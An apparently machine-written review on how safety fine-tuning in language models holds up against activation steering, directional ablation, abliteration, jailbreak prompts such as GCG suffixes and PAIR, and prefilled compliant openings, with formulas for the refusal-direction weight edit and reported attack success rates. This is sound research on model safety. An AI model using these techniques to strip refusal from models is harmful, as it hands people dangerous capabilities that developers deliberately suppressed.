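# How safety fine-tuning holds up when activation edits and adversarial prompts are combined

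## Safety fine-tuning and the ways to act against it

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Pretraining gives the model its knowledge and most of its skills, including the ability to write things its developer doesn't want it to write. The current practice goes back to about 2022, when Bai, Jones and colleagues used people's judgements of answers to turn pretrained models into assistants (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

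People can try to get answers to requests a model would refuse by changing the prompt or the model's internals. A jailbreak prompt is an input, written by a person or found by automated search, that gets the model to answer such a request. An activation edit changes the model's internal vectors while it runs, or changes its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to the same effect. A combined attack applies two or more of these interventions to the same model on the same request.

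A common claim is that trained refusal survives an activation edit or an adversarial prompt alone but fails when the two are combined. If that were right, testing attacks one at a time would miss most of the danger, and blocking either one would restore most of the safety.

Combining an adversarial prompt with a model edit only sometimes works better than the stronger attack alone. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested the same models with no attack, prefilling, abliteration, and both together. Prefilling starts the model's answer with compliant words for it to continue. Abliteration edits the weights to permanently remove an internal signal tied to refusal. On Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer was 13% with no attack, 20% with prefilling, 85% with abliteration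 and 86% with both. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 16%, 37%, 59% and 89%, so combining the attacks added 30 points over abliteration alone. When the 8-billion model had first been trained with SEAM, a safeguard meant to preserve refusal after users modify a released model, abliteration alone reached 96% on another set of requests, and adding prefilling lowered this to 88%. The abliteration figures overstate how well a single edit works, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit on the 8-billion model and counted a request as answered if any version worked.

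So one paper already holds all three outcomes. Telling them apart takes some idea of what refusal training does to a model.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers mostly use three methods for safety fine-tuning, often one after another. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to choose the better answer in each pair, fit a reward model that predicts their choices, and then train the language model to score well with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

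*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic collects preference data for refusal. Crowdworkers deliberately write prompts likely to draw harmful responses, compare two responses from the model, and mark the more harmless one. Other workers' judgements of helpfulness form a separate dataset. Models trained on both datasets were significantly more harmless than models trained on helpfulness alone, so the method works on ordinary requests. But it deals only with which answer the model gives to which prompt, and no step checks what the model still knows.

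The training objective also gives little reason to expect safety fine-tuning to erase anything from the model. RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, which grows with the distance between the new model's answer probabilities and those of the model it started from. The distance is measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. DPO optimises the same objective by a different method. Rafailov and colleagues give two good reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the answers from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones. It also favours changes in behaviour that keep the new model close to the old one.

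According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI combined two safeguards in these released models. It first filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining text. It then taught the models to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before answering.

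### Why the harmful knowledge usually stays

That filtering step is there because fine-tuning is bad at removing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) adopt Jain and colleagues' (2023) description of fine-tuning as typically learning a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. A little more fine-tuning on a relevant task then brings those capabilities back. They also cite a series of results, consistent with this description, in which several hundred steps of further fine-tuning, or fewer, undid the safeguards from tamper-resistant training.

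Kuo and colleagues obtained harmful answers using abliteration and a generic prefilled opening. Neither contains harmful information, so whatever those answers contained had to be in the model already. Fine-tuning on harmful text is a less conclusive test because it could teach the model new things. Repeated sampling provides weaker evidence. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that it can produce unsafe behaviour after an initial refusal, and they take this to suggest that training made the behaviour less probable without excluding it.

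Filtering is the main exception, and it has limits of its own. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without the documents their filters had flagged for dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped about 8% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, more than ten times what the same team's post-training baselines managed. They could still use dangerous information when someone put it in front of them, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped with that. No defence in the study held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the material. (Filtering also suits facts better than general skills. It is hard to see which documents one would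 remove to stop a model from writing a cruel letter.)

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

If the model still has the knowledge after safety fine-tuning, it must compute its refusal while producing an answer, and an activation edit interferes directly with that computation.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers and vectors of 2,880 numbers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector by itself. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the running total:

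vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is a running total, kept as one vector per token, that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process. Because the layers pass information to each other only through this stream, a change made to it at an early layer reaches every later layer.

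A direction in the residual stream is an arrow in that 2,880-dimensional space, and the dot product of a vector with the arrow measures how far the vector points along it. Many researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong and a weak version of this hypothesis, neither of which has been proved. In the strong version, directions are the best representation of every concept a model uses, while in the weak version this is true of only some concepts.

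In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. When they removed the component along this direction from the residual stream, an edit called directional ablation, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they instead added the direction as a fixed vector, an edit called steering, the models refused harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Abliteration makes directional ablation permanent by editing the weights. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that can switch refusal on and off need not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal, which matters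 for combined attacks.

Prompts change the same residual stream indirectly, since different tokens produce different vectors. Arditi and colleagues found that one kind of jailbreak prompt, a string of odd text found by search and added to the request, suppresses the same direction that their edit removes. Combining that prompt with the edit might therefore achieve little. Prefilling instead sets the opening words of the answer, where refusals usually appear. Whether a second intervention helps should depend on whether the first has already had the same effect.

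### Who can apply which combination

A person who can only write prompts can affect the residual stream only through text. Such a user can still combine methods by stacking one prompting trick on another, revising a prompt in light of the model's replies, and asking repeatedly. Some of these users can also prefill the model's response. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, prefilling is a normal feature for constraining a response, and models that don't support it return an error. The host therefore decides whether to offer prefilling and can withdraw it.

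A developer who steers a hosted model is an intermediate case. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that adds a steering vector for an innocent purpose, such as fewer needless refusals or tidier output in JSON (a standard data format), and then opens the model to the public. The attacker can send prompts and read replies but cannot see or control the steering. The attack still combines both methods, because the developer has unwittingly supplied the activation edit. Jailbreaks succeeded more often against the steered models.

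Some services have let outside customers steer models themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) built one, described in *NNsight and NDIF*, that lets researchers study the internals of very large models remotely. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered another called Ember, which ran open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. API Evangelist's *Goodfire* entry reports that the company is now incorporating this work into a platform named Silico. Customers can combine steering with any prompt, but only within the host's rules. For example, according to Goodfire's *our approach to safety*, the company removed internal features associated with harmful content from the set that customers could adjust, and filtered both inputs and outputs.

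A person who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without anyone filtering its use. They can steer, ablate, abliterate, prefill, write jailbreak prompts, delete the developer's standing instructions, fine-tune, and combine all of these methods. Searching through many edits also takes few resources, so counting the best of 96 is less unfair than it sounds. Kuo and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep two copies, sending harmless requests to the intact model and harmful ones to the edited one, so damage to the edited copy's general ability need not hinder the attacker much. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it can neither add further protections nor revoke access after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's companion study of the same models, assumes that adversaries could disable some of the safety behaviour.

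The claim about one intervention and two therefore hardly matters for someone with the weights of an ordinary chat model, because abliteration alone is often enough. It matters more for weights that carry an extra safeguard, and most for hosted models, where the edit and the prompt can come from different people who may not know about each other.

### Counting successes

Nearly all the evidence comes as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a response judged harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it for a given harmful behaviour *y* as

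ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where the *xᵢ* are N attempts to elicit the behaviour, *f* is the model, and *c* is a judge, usually another model, that returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Everything rests on *c*: Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks, requests translated into languages with little training data, at 96.0% with a keyword judge and 2.7% with a language model as judge. Length matters as well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model may generate can shift the result by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512.

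Attack success rate (ASR) should be reported with a second measure, because a model that refuses every request gets the best possible ASR, zero. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs it with the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Four collections supply most of the requests:

- HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, from cybercrime to copyright violation, of which 400 are text and 110 involve images.
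- AdvBench, which came with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions.
- BeaverTails, by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, contains 333,963 annotations of question-and-answer pairs, drawn from 16,851 prompts and labelled for 14 kinds of harm.
- JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, contains 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic.

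Two "HarmBench" scores may not cover the same questions. Xiong and colleagues used all 400 text requests in HarmBench, while Arditi and colleagues used a subset of 159 for their comparison with other jailbreaks. The benchmarks also overlap, so agreement between them is somewhat weaker confirmation than it looks. Chao and colleagues, for example, took 18% of their harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition.

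## Activation edits without adversarial prompts

In the simplest case, someone edits a model's activations and then makes a harmful request in ordinary wording. The more often this works, the less an adversarial prompt can add. Results vary widely, even within one model. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, one edit meant to remove refusal had no effect, while another removed almost all of it.

### Steering

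Steering usually acts at one layer and on every token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is a token's residual-stream vector before the edit, h′ is the vector after it, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength of the edit. A negative α shifts h in the opposite direction from v. The edit changes the input to later layers but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The usual way to build v is to compare two sets of examples that differ in one property. To steer towards formal writing, a researcher runs the model on formal and informal texts, records the activations at some layer, averages each set, and subtracts:

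v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

Averaging cancels much of what varies within each set, but not differences that happen to correlate with the property. If the formal texts are more often about law, for example, v will point partly towards law.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides steering vectors without hand-picked contrasting examples. It is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a very large set of units, only a few of which can be active at once. Because of this limit, a unit often responds to one recognisable concept, such as Python programming. Each unit has its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can find the unit for a concept and steer the model along its direction.

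In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether either kind of vector unintentionally damages refusal. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B in 1,000 random directions each and gave them the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, all of which the unsteered models refused. They kept the steering moderate so that general ability hardly suffered. Llama lost less than 1% accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. When it called an answer harmful, human checkers agreed 94% of the time.

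Random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over all requests and vectors, the rate was 4.6% on Llama and 3.8% on Qwen. Llama complied most often with requests involving fraud and deception, at 13%, while its rate for sexual content and economic harm was 0.1%. With much stronger steering, Llama complied with one test request 18% of the time, which is outside the range in the paper's abstract. Although any one random vector usually fails, the risk still matters to a company steering a product that answers millions of requests, and to anyone facing an attacker who can try many vectors.

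SAE vectors did similar damage to random ones. Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 SAE vectors on Llama and again got an average of 4.6%, but at a different layer, so the two averages are only loosely comparable. In a like-for-like test on a single request, SAE vectors were 1 to 4 points worse for safety than random ones. Of the 1,000 vectors, 817 broke refusal on at least one request. (The paper gives two counts for those that broke at least five: 353 in the text and 668 in a figure caption.) The most damaging vectors had harmless-sounding labels, such as "brand identity", and even the worst broke only 35 requests out of 100. A vector's success on one category of harm was a poor guide to its success on another, so a company can't easily screen out the dangerous ones by testing each on a few prompts.

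The "brand identity" unit also worked through Goodfire's public steering service at its default settings. The model complied with one request after a disclaimer and presented its harmful answer to another as fiction.

In the study's most effective attack, Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same request, then tried the result on the other 99 requests. On average, compliance was about four times as high as with random steering. On Falcon3 7B it rose from 5.7% to 63.4%. On Llama 3.1 70B it reached 50.4%, about double the rate for a random vector, and on Qwen2.5 32B the method worked less well. These rates aren't comparable with the 4.6% above, because here the team had tuned the steering strength for attack. A plausible reason for the gain is that the 20 vectors share a small useful component. Averaging keeps that component and shrinks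 the unrelated remainder by a factor of about √20, or 4.5.

None of these edits seems to work by directly cancelling the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues compared the harmful SAE vectors with a known refusal direction and found cosine similarities near zero, meaning the vectors were nearly at right angles to it. Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles to any given direction. The researchers suggest that steering instead disturbs the earlier processing from which refusal forms.

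*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that vectors built from contrasting examples partly overlap the refusal direction. This overlap doesn't fully explain the loss of safety. According to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), earlier work found that removing the refusal direction from a steering vector did not fully restore safety. That paper's method instead learns which direction within the vector reduces safety and removes it. The vector still steers usefully, and the model keeps its safety.

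Some models hold up well even when steered toward harm. *Steering Awareness* (2025) built a harmful-compliance vector from 50 contrasting pairs and applied it to Qwen 2.5 32B on 100 AdvBench requests. The model complied with 1% of them unsteered and 13% at the strongest of three settings. The paper also tested a copy of the model fine-tuned for a harmless purpose, noticing when it was being steered. That copy complied with 23% of requests unsteered and 49% at the strongest setting. If the effects of fine-tuning and steering had simply added together, the rate would have been 35%. A pattern-matching judge produced these figures, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the fine-tuning clearly made the model easier to steer into harm.

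### Directional ablation

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, however much of a property it already contains. Directional ablation removes whatever amount is there. The recipe starts from the same subtraction of averages:

1. r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)
2. Divide r by its length, so that its length becomes 1.
3. h′ = h − (r·h)r

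Multiplying r by the dot product r·h gives the part of h that lies along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that part.

A toy model has a two-dimensional residual stream, with a mean activation of (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is r = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request produces the activation h = (2, 6), whose component along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6. The edit subtracts 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8), leaving h′ = (−1.6, 1.2). The component of h′ along r is 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.

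Steering with the unnormalised difference at α = −1 would have given (2, 6) − (3, 4) = (−1, 2), which still has a component of 1 along r. Steering can remove too little or too much of this component, depending on the request, while ablation always reduces it to zero. But the harmless average, (1, 1), has a component of 1.4 along r. Ablation removes that too, which is one reason it can disturb ordinary answers.

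The same edit can be made once, in the weights. Each attention part and each feed-forward block ends in a matrix W, which turns the block's internal result x into the vector Wx that it adds to the residual stream. Replace that matrix with

W′ = W − r rᵀW

and the block adds W′x = Wx − r(r·Wx), which is its old output with the component along r already gone. In the toy model, a block that would have added (2, 6) now adds (−1.6, 1.2). The embedding matrix, which turns each token into its first vector, needs the same treatment, as do any constants the blocks add. The residual stream is a sum of these contributions. If none of them has a component along r, the sum has none at any layer, just as if someone had ablated it there every time. This is why abliteration needs no special software once someone has edited the weights.

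The equivalence fails in some newer designs. Recent Gemma and OLMo models multiply each coordinate of a block's output by its own learned factor before adding it to the stream. If that factor doubles the second coordinate in the toy model, (−1.6, 1.2) becomes (−1.6, 2.4), which again has a component of 0.96 along r. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, corrected one version of the edit for this effect on four such models. The correction reduced refusal by a further 3 to 20 points, but on two of the four models the corrected edit lowered average capability by 8 and 21 points.

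### The thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models, averaging each model's activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position near the end of the prompt. They then used a small validation set to choose the candidate that best removed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, while changing little else.

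Answers to 100 JailbreakBench requests were scored in two ways because each method has limitations. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" detects refusals but doesn't distinguish harmful answers from gibberish. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labels whether the content is harmful. Ablation reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers on all the models.

Results on HarmBench are less uniform. Arditi and colleagues tested the weight edit on three Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and got harmful answers to 78% to 84% of requests, compared with 7% to 10% for the unedited models. On three Llama 2 models, the rates were 23%, 7% and 4%. These tests used each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Without it, the Llama 2 rates rose to between 61% and 80%, while Qwen's hardly changed. Llama 2's system prompt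 therefore restored most of the refusal that the edit had removed, but anyone with the weights can delete that prompt. It contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, though further tests suggested that the wording alone doesn't explain the gap.

The team also tested whether the edits harmed general ability, since a jailbreak is of little use if it ruins the model. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on tests of broad knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Across all the models, nearly all the changes were within the margin of error, with Qwen 7B and Yi 34B as the exceptions. The team read the outputs and judged that the edited models stayed coherent.

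Scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, with drops of 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of the largest models. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse, so editing refusal might well change the answers. Part of the loss may also come from an imprecise direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found a direction by optimisation instead of averaging, and cut the TruthfulQA loss by 40% on average.

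Arditi and colleagues describe their result as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract the direction. They also leave open what the direction represents. It might be refusal itself, or it might be "harm" or "danger", which then leads the model to refuse.

### One direction, several, or a cone

Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether refusal has a single direction. This matters for combined attacks because, if refusal has only one mechanism, a second edit is redundant once the first has removed it.

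Wollschläger and colleagues trained their directions by gradient descent to meet two conditions. Adding more of the direction must make the model refuse more, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests while leaving harmless ones alone. They then looked for sets of directions b₁, …, bₙ, all at right angles, such that every mixture

λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

also meets the conditions. Such a set of mixtures is a cone. In two dimensions it is the wedge between two arrows. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added, so the outer dimensions are less convincing than the first few.

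The refusal directions in a cone could still all act on one mechanism. Being perpendicular doesn't make them independent, because a model's layers are not linear. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also grew weaker in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if ablating either one leaves the model's expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed. On Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each of these directions added to the ablation, and with four it exceeded the rate from ablating the ordinary averaged direction. Ablating several averaged directions from different layers gave no such gain. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, though the combined ablation was tested on only one small model.

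Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, took a different route to several directions. Instead of averaging all harmful prompts into one point, they fitted a grid of 16 points to the cloud of activations that harmful prompts produce. Subtracting the harmless average from each point gave 16 related directions, and a search then picked between two and seven to ablate together. These are some of their success rates on 159 HarmBench requests, with the optimised direction of Wollschläger and colleagues for comparison:

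| Model | One averaged direction | One optimised direction | Two directions | Best of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 1% | 8% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 32% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen 14B | 75% | 46% | 75% | 92% |

Piras and colleagues conclude that refusal occupies a region that one direction can't capture. Their Llama results support this, but their Gemma 2 9B results offer little or no support. A single well-chosen direction already reaches a 92% success rate on Gemma, so most of the gap came from a poor first direction. The comparison also favours the multi-direction method, which got up to 512 search trials guided by the success rate itself. The single-direction baseline for Llama 2 7B is uncertain too, because Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had measured.

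Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, also studied refusals for reasons other than harm. They computed 11 directions from 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, crime, professional advice, requests the model has no means to fulfil, and questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs nearly orthogonal. Yet steering towards refusal had nearly the same effect with almost any of them. As the models refused more harmful requests, they also refused more harmless ones. The style of refusal varied with the direction, from moral objection to a terse expression of confusion.

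At the strengths in their main results, though, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, harmless requests included. Directions will look alike when all of them have hit the ceiling. The similarity also disappears when the aim is to remove refusal. Ablating a direction from one category turned few refusals into answers on Gemma 2 9B, between 0% and 14%, and between 14% and 39% on Llama 3 8B. On Qwen 7B the range ran from 1% to 74%. A single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories did far better, at 81%, 70% and 87%. (Joad and colleagues also write that ablating their safety direction made safety-related refusals collapse, which is hard to square with the low figures for that direction in the same paper.)

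They explain this using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A small core of SAE units was active across all kinds of refusal, while many other units were specific to particular topics and styles. A direction derived from a broad mixture of prompts presumably captures more of the core, while one from a narrow category captures more of the specific units.

Part of this dispute is over what "one direction" means. There is good evidence that removing one direction is enough to defeat refusal in many models, and the mixed direction of Joad and colleagues adds to it. But refusal seems to involve more than that direction, given the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B and the Llama results of Piras and colleagues. These findings are compatible, because removing one direction can defeat refusal even if other directions also contribute to it.

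A small course project on the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 suggests that a second edit sometimes reaches something the first has missed. Removing the refusal direction was about 1.9 times as effective as boosting an SAE unit that is active on harmful prompts. Doing both was about 1.85 times as effective as removal alone at drawing out harmful answers, with slightly worse performance on harmless tasks. This was a tiny model with little tuning, so the numbers won't generalize far. Young got the opposite result on much larger models. A refined edit along one direction left less refusal than an edit along four directions in six of eight cases, with the same number of search trials for each.

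### Recovering from steering

Models can appear to resist activation steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated concept. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was steered towards body positions and began to explain probability in terms of standing and sitting. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, this time staying mostly on the subject.

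The team set the steering strong enough that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, improved their answers in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. Instructing the 70B model to get back on track whenever its answer drifted raised its rate of successful recovery to 14.8%.

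McKenzie and colleagues then tested what triggers the restart by giving an unsteered copy of the model the opening of an off-topic answer and letting it continue. The unsteered copy restarted more often than the steered model, in 7% to 13.5% of cases against 2% to 3%, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded, against about half under steering. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, without a separate internal signal that something is wrong. It is harder to explain how the steered model stays on topic afterwards, since the steering continues. In a further test, continuations after a genuine self-correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 after an equally long on-topic passage and 8.7 with no preceding text. The recent text accounts for about half of the improvement, and something else accounts for the rest.

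These results don't show that refusal survives steering. All the questions were harmless, and McKenzie and colleagues list steering towards harmful content as an open problem. There is also reason to expect that the mechanism won't transfer to refusal. The model recovers the topic of the request, and a harmful answer to a harmful request is on topic, so nothing in the text looks out of place to trigger a restart. If steering pushed a model off a harmful subject, recovery would bring it back to that subject. Korznikov and colleagues saw a closer parallel, in which the model began a harmful answer with a disclaimer and then carried on with the answer.

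Another mechanism would have to restore refusal itself. Later layers can partly compensate for a component removed from earlier ones. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay dormant until an edit suppresses the features before them. Either mechanism would leave a model refusing after a single edit, with no visible reversal in its response.

### Which single edits refusal withstands

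Young's November 2026 study is the most recent broad test of abliteration. It followed a claim by the developer of one editing method that removing a refusal direction increasingly fails on new models. Young edited older and newer models from four families, with 22 to 32 billion parameters. Every method got 100 search trials and the same cap on how much the edit could change the model's first word on harmless prompts. Young then tested each edited model on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search. The table shows the share of prompts each model still refused. "Plain" removes one averaged direction, and "refined" removes one direction while limiting side effects. "Fitted" uses no direction and instead adjusts each weight matrix so that harmful prompts produce outputs like those of harmless ones.

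| Model | Unedited | Plain, one direction | Refined, one direction | Four directions | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77% | 47% | 4% | 43% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 90% | 74% | 14% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 74% | 45% | 65% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% | 90% | 40% | 68% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83% | 34% | 4% | 27% | 13% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84% | 68% | 65% | 42% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 2409 | 56% | 33% | 7% | 4% | 5% |
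| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 29% | 4% | 7% | 4% |

Newer models were not always harder to edit. OLMo supports the developer's claim most clearly: the direction-based edits left on average 37 points more refusal on the newer release. They left about the same amount on both Mistral models, and on Gemma the fitted edit worked far better on the newer model. However, each cell comes from a single search. When Young repeated the searches on two smaller models, refusal changed by a median of 9 points and once by 25, so only the large differences in the table mean much.

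The high refusal rates in the table also reflect the limits of the search more than the robustness of the models. Volunteers had already published abliterated versions of some of these models. One version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, and one of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7%, with average capability within a point of the original. Their outputs on harmless prompts had drifted further from the original models than Young's had, but an attacker may well accept that. Refusal rates are an imperfect measure of harm, though a separate classifier judged 75% of the unrefused answers in the main study to be harmful.

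Ordinary safety fine-tuning withstands most single steering vectors not selected for harm. On at least one 32-billion-parameter model, it also largely withstood a vector built for harm. It sometimes withstands a plain ablation of one averaged direction. Gemma 4 31B did so even after 100 search trials, and Llama 2 did so while its system prompt was in place. Safety fine-tuning rarely withstands an attacker who can try several kinds of edit and keep the best. In seven of Young's eight models, at least one edit cut refusal to 14% or less without an adversarial prompt. Models with extra training against such edits and models that reason before they answer are separate cases. The first half of the common claim, that refusal survives an activation edit alone, holds for ordinary open chat models under many edits, including some tuned ones, but seldom under the best edit an attacker can find.

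## What adversarial prompts and prefilled openings change inside the model

Contrary to the common claim, refusal does not always survive an adversarial prompt alone. As with activation edits, that depends on the prompt and the model. For combined attacks, what a successful prompt changes inside the model also matters.

### Templates, suffixes and rewriting

A fixed template is text that a person writes once and wraps around any request. It might give the model a role, present the request as fiction, forbid the usual refusal phrases, or demand an unusual format. An optimised suffix is a string of tokens that a search program finds and adds to the end of a request. The best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to begin its response by complying. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish.

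In automated rewriting, another language model rewrites the adversarial prompt. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacking model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply with a score, and revises the prompt. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) develops several revisions at once and discards the weak ones. CoP (Composition of Principles) gives the attacking model a set of human-written rewriting principles to combine. These methods need only the target's replies, so an outsider can run them against a hosted model.

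Success rates vary widely by method and model. Most off-the-shelf prompts usually fail, but the best of them usually succeed on some models. Arditi and colleagues compare several of these methods with their own edit, using HarmBench requests and each model's default system prompt. On Llama 2 7B, human-written templates succeeded 0.1% of the time, PAIR 7.5%, and GCG suffixes optimized separately for each request 34.5%. On Qwen 7B the figures were 28.4%, 58.0% and 79.5%. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested 35 attack methods with 300 harmful requests on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The median method succeeded on 2% to 26% of requests, depending on the model. The best method reached only 14% on Llama 3.2 3B but over 90% on Ministral 8B.

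### Why a compliant opening works

Prefilling leaves the prompt alone and fixes the first words of the answer. To see why that matters, split a response of n tokens into an opening of k tokens and a continuation:

P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁…yₖ | x) × P(yₖ₊₁…yₙ | x, y₁…yₖ)

The probability of a response to a given request is the probability that the model produces the response's opening, multiplied by the probability of the continuation given the request and that opening. Prefilling sets the first factor to 1 for an opening the attacker chooses, and the model samples only the continuation.

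Suppose a model opens compliantly on 1% of harmful requests, 60% of those answers are harmful, and answers that open with a refusal never are. Its attack success rate is 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.6%. Prefilling a compliant opening raises the rate to 60% without changing the model.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens, a problem they call shallow safety alignment. They compared the predictions of the chat and pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

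They also showed that a prefilled refusal alone can greatly reduce harmful answers. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers prefilled a short apology and refusal. For pretrained Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models learn from pretraining that a refusal is rarely followed by compliance.

The reverse also worked. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens from a harmful answer, the chat models' harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. (Those tokens came from real harmful answers, so the longer openings may have supplied some content as well as a compliant tone.)

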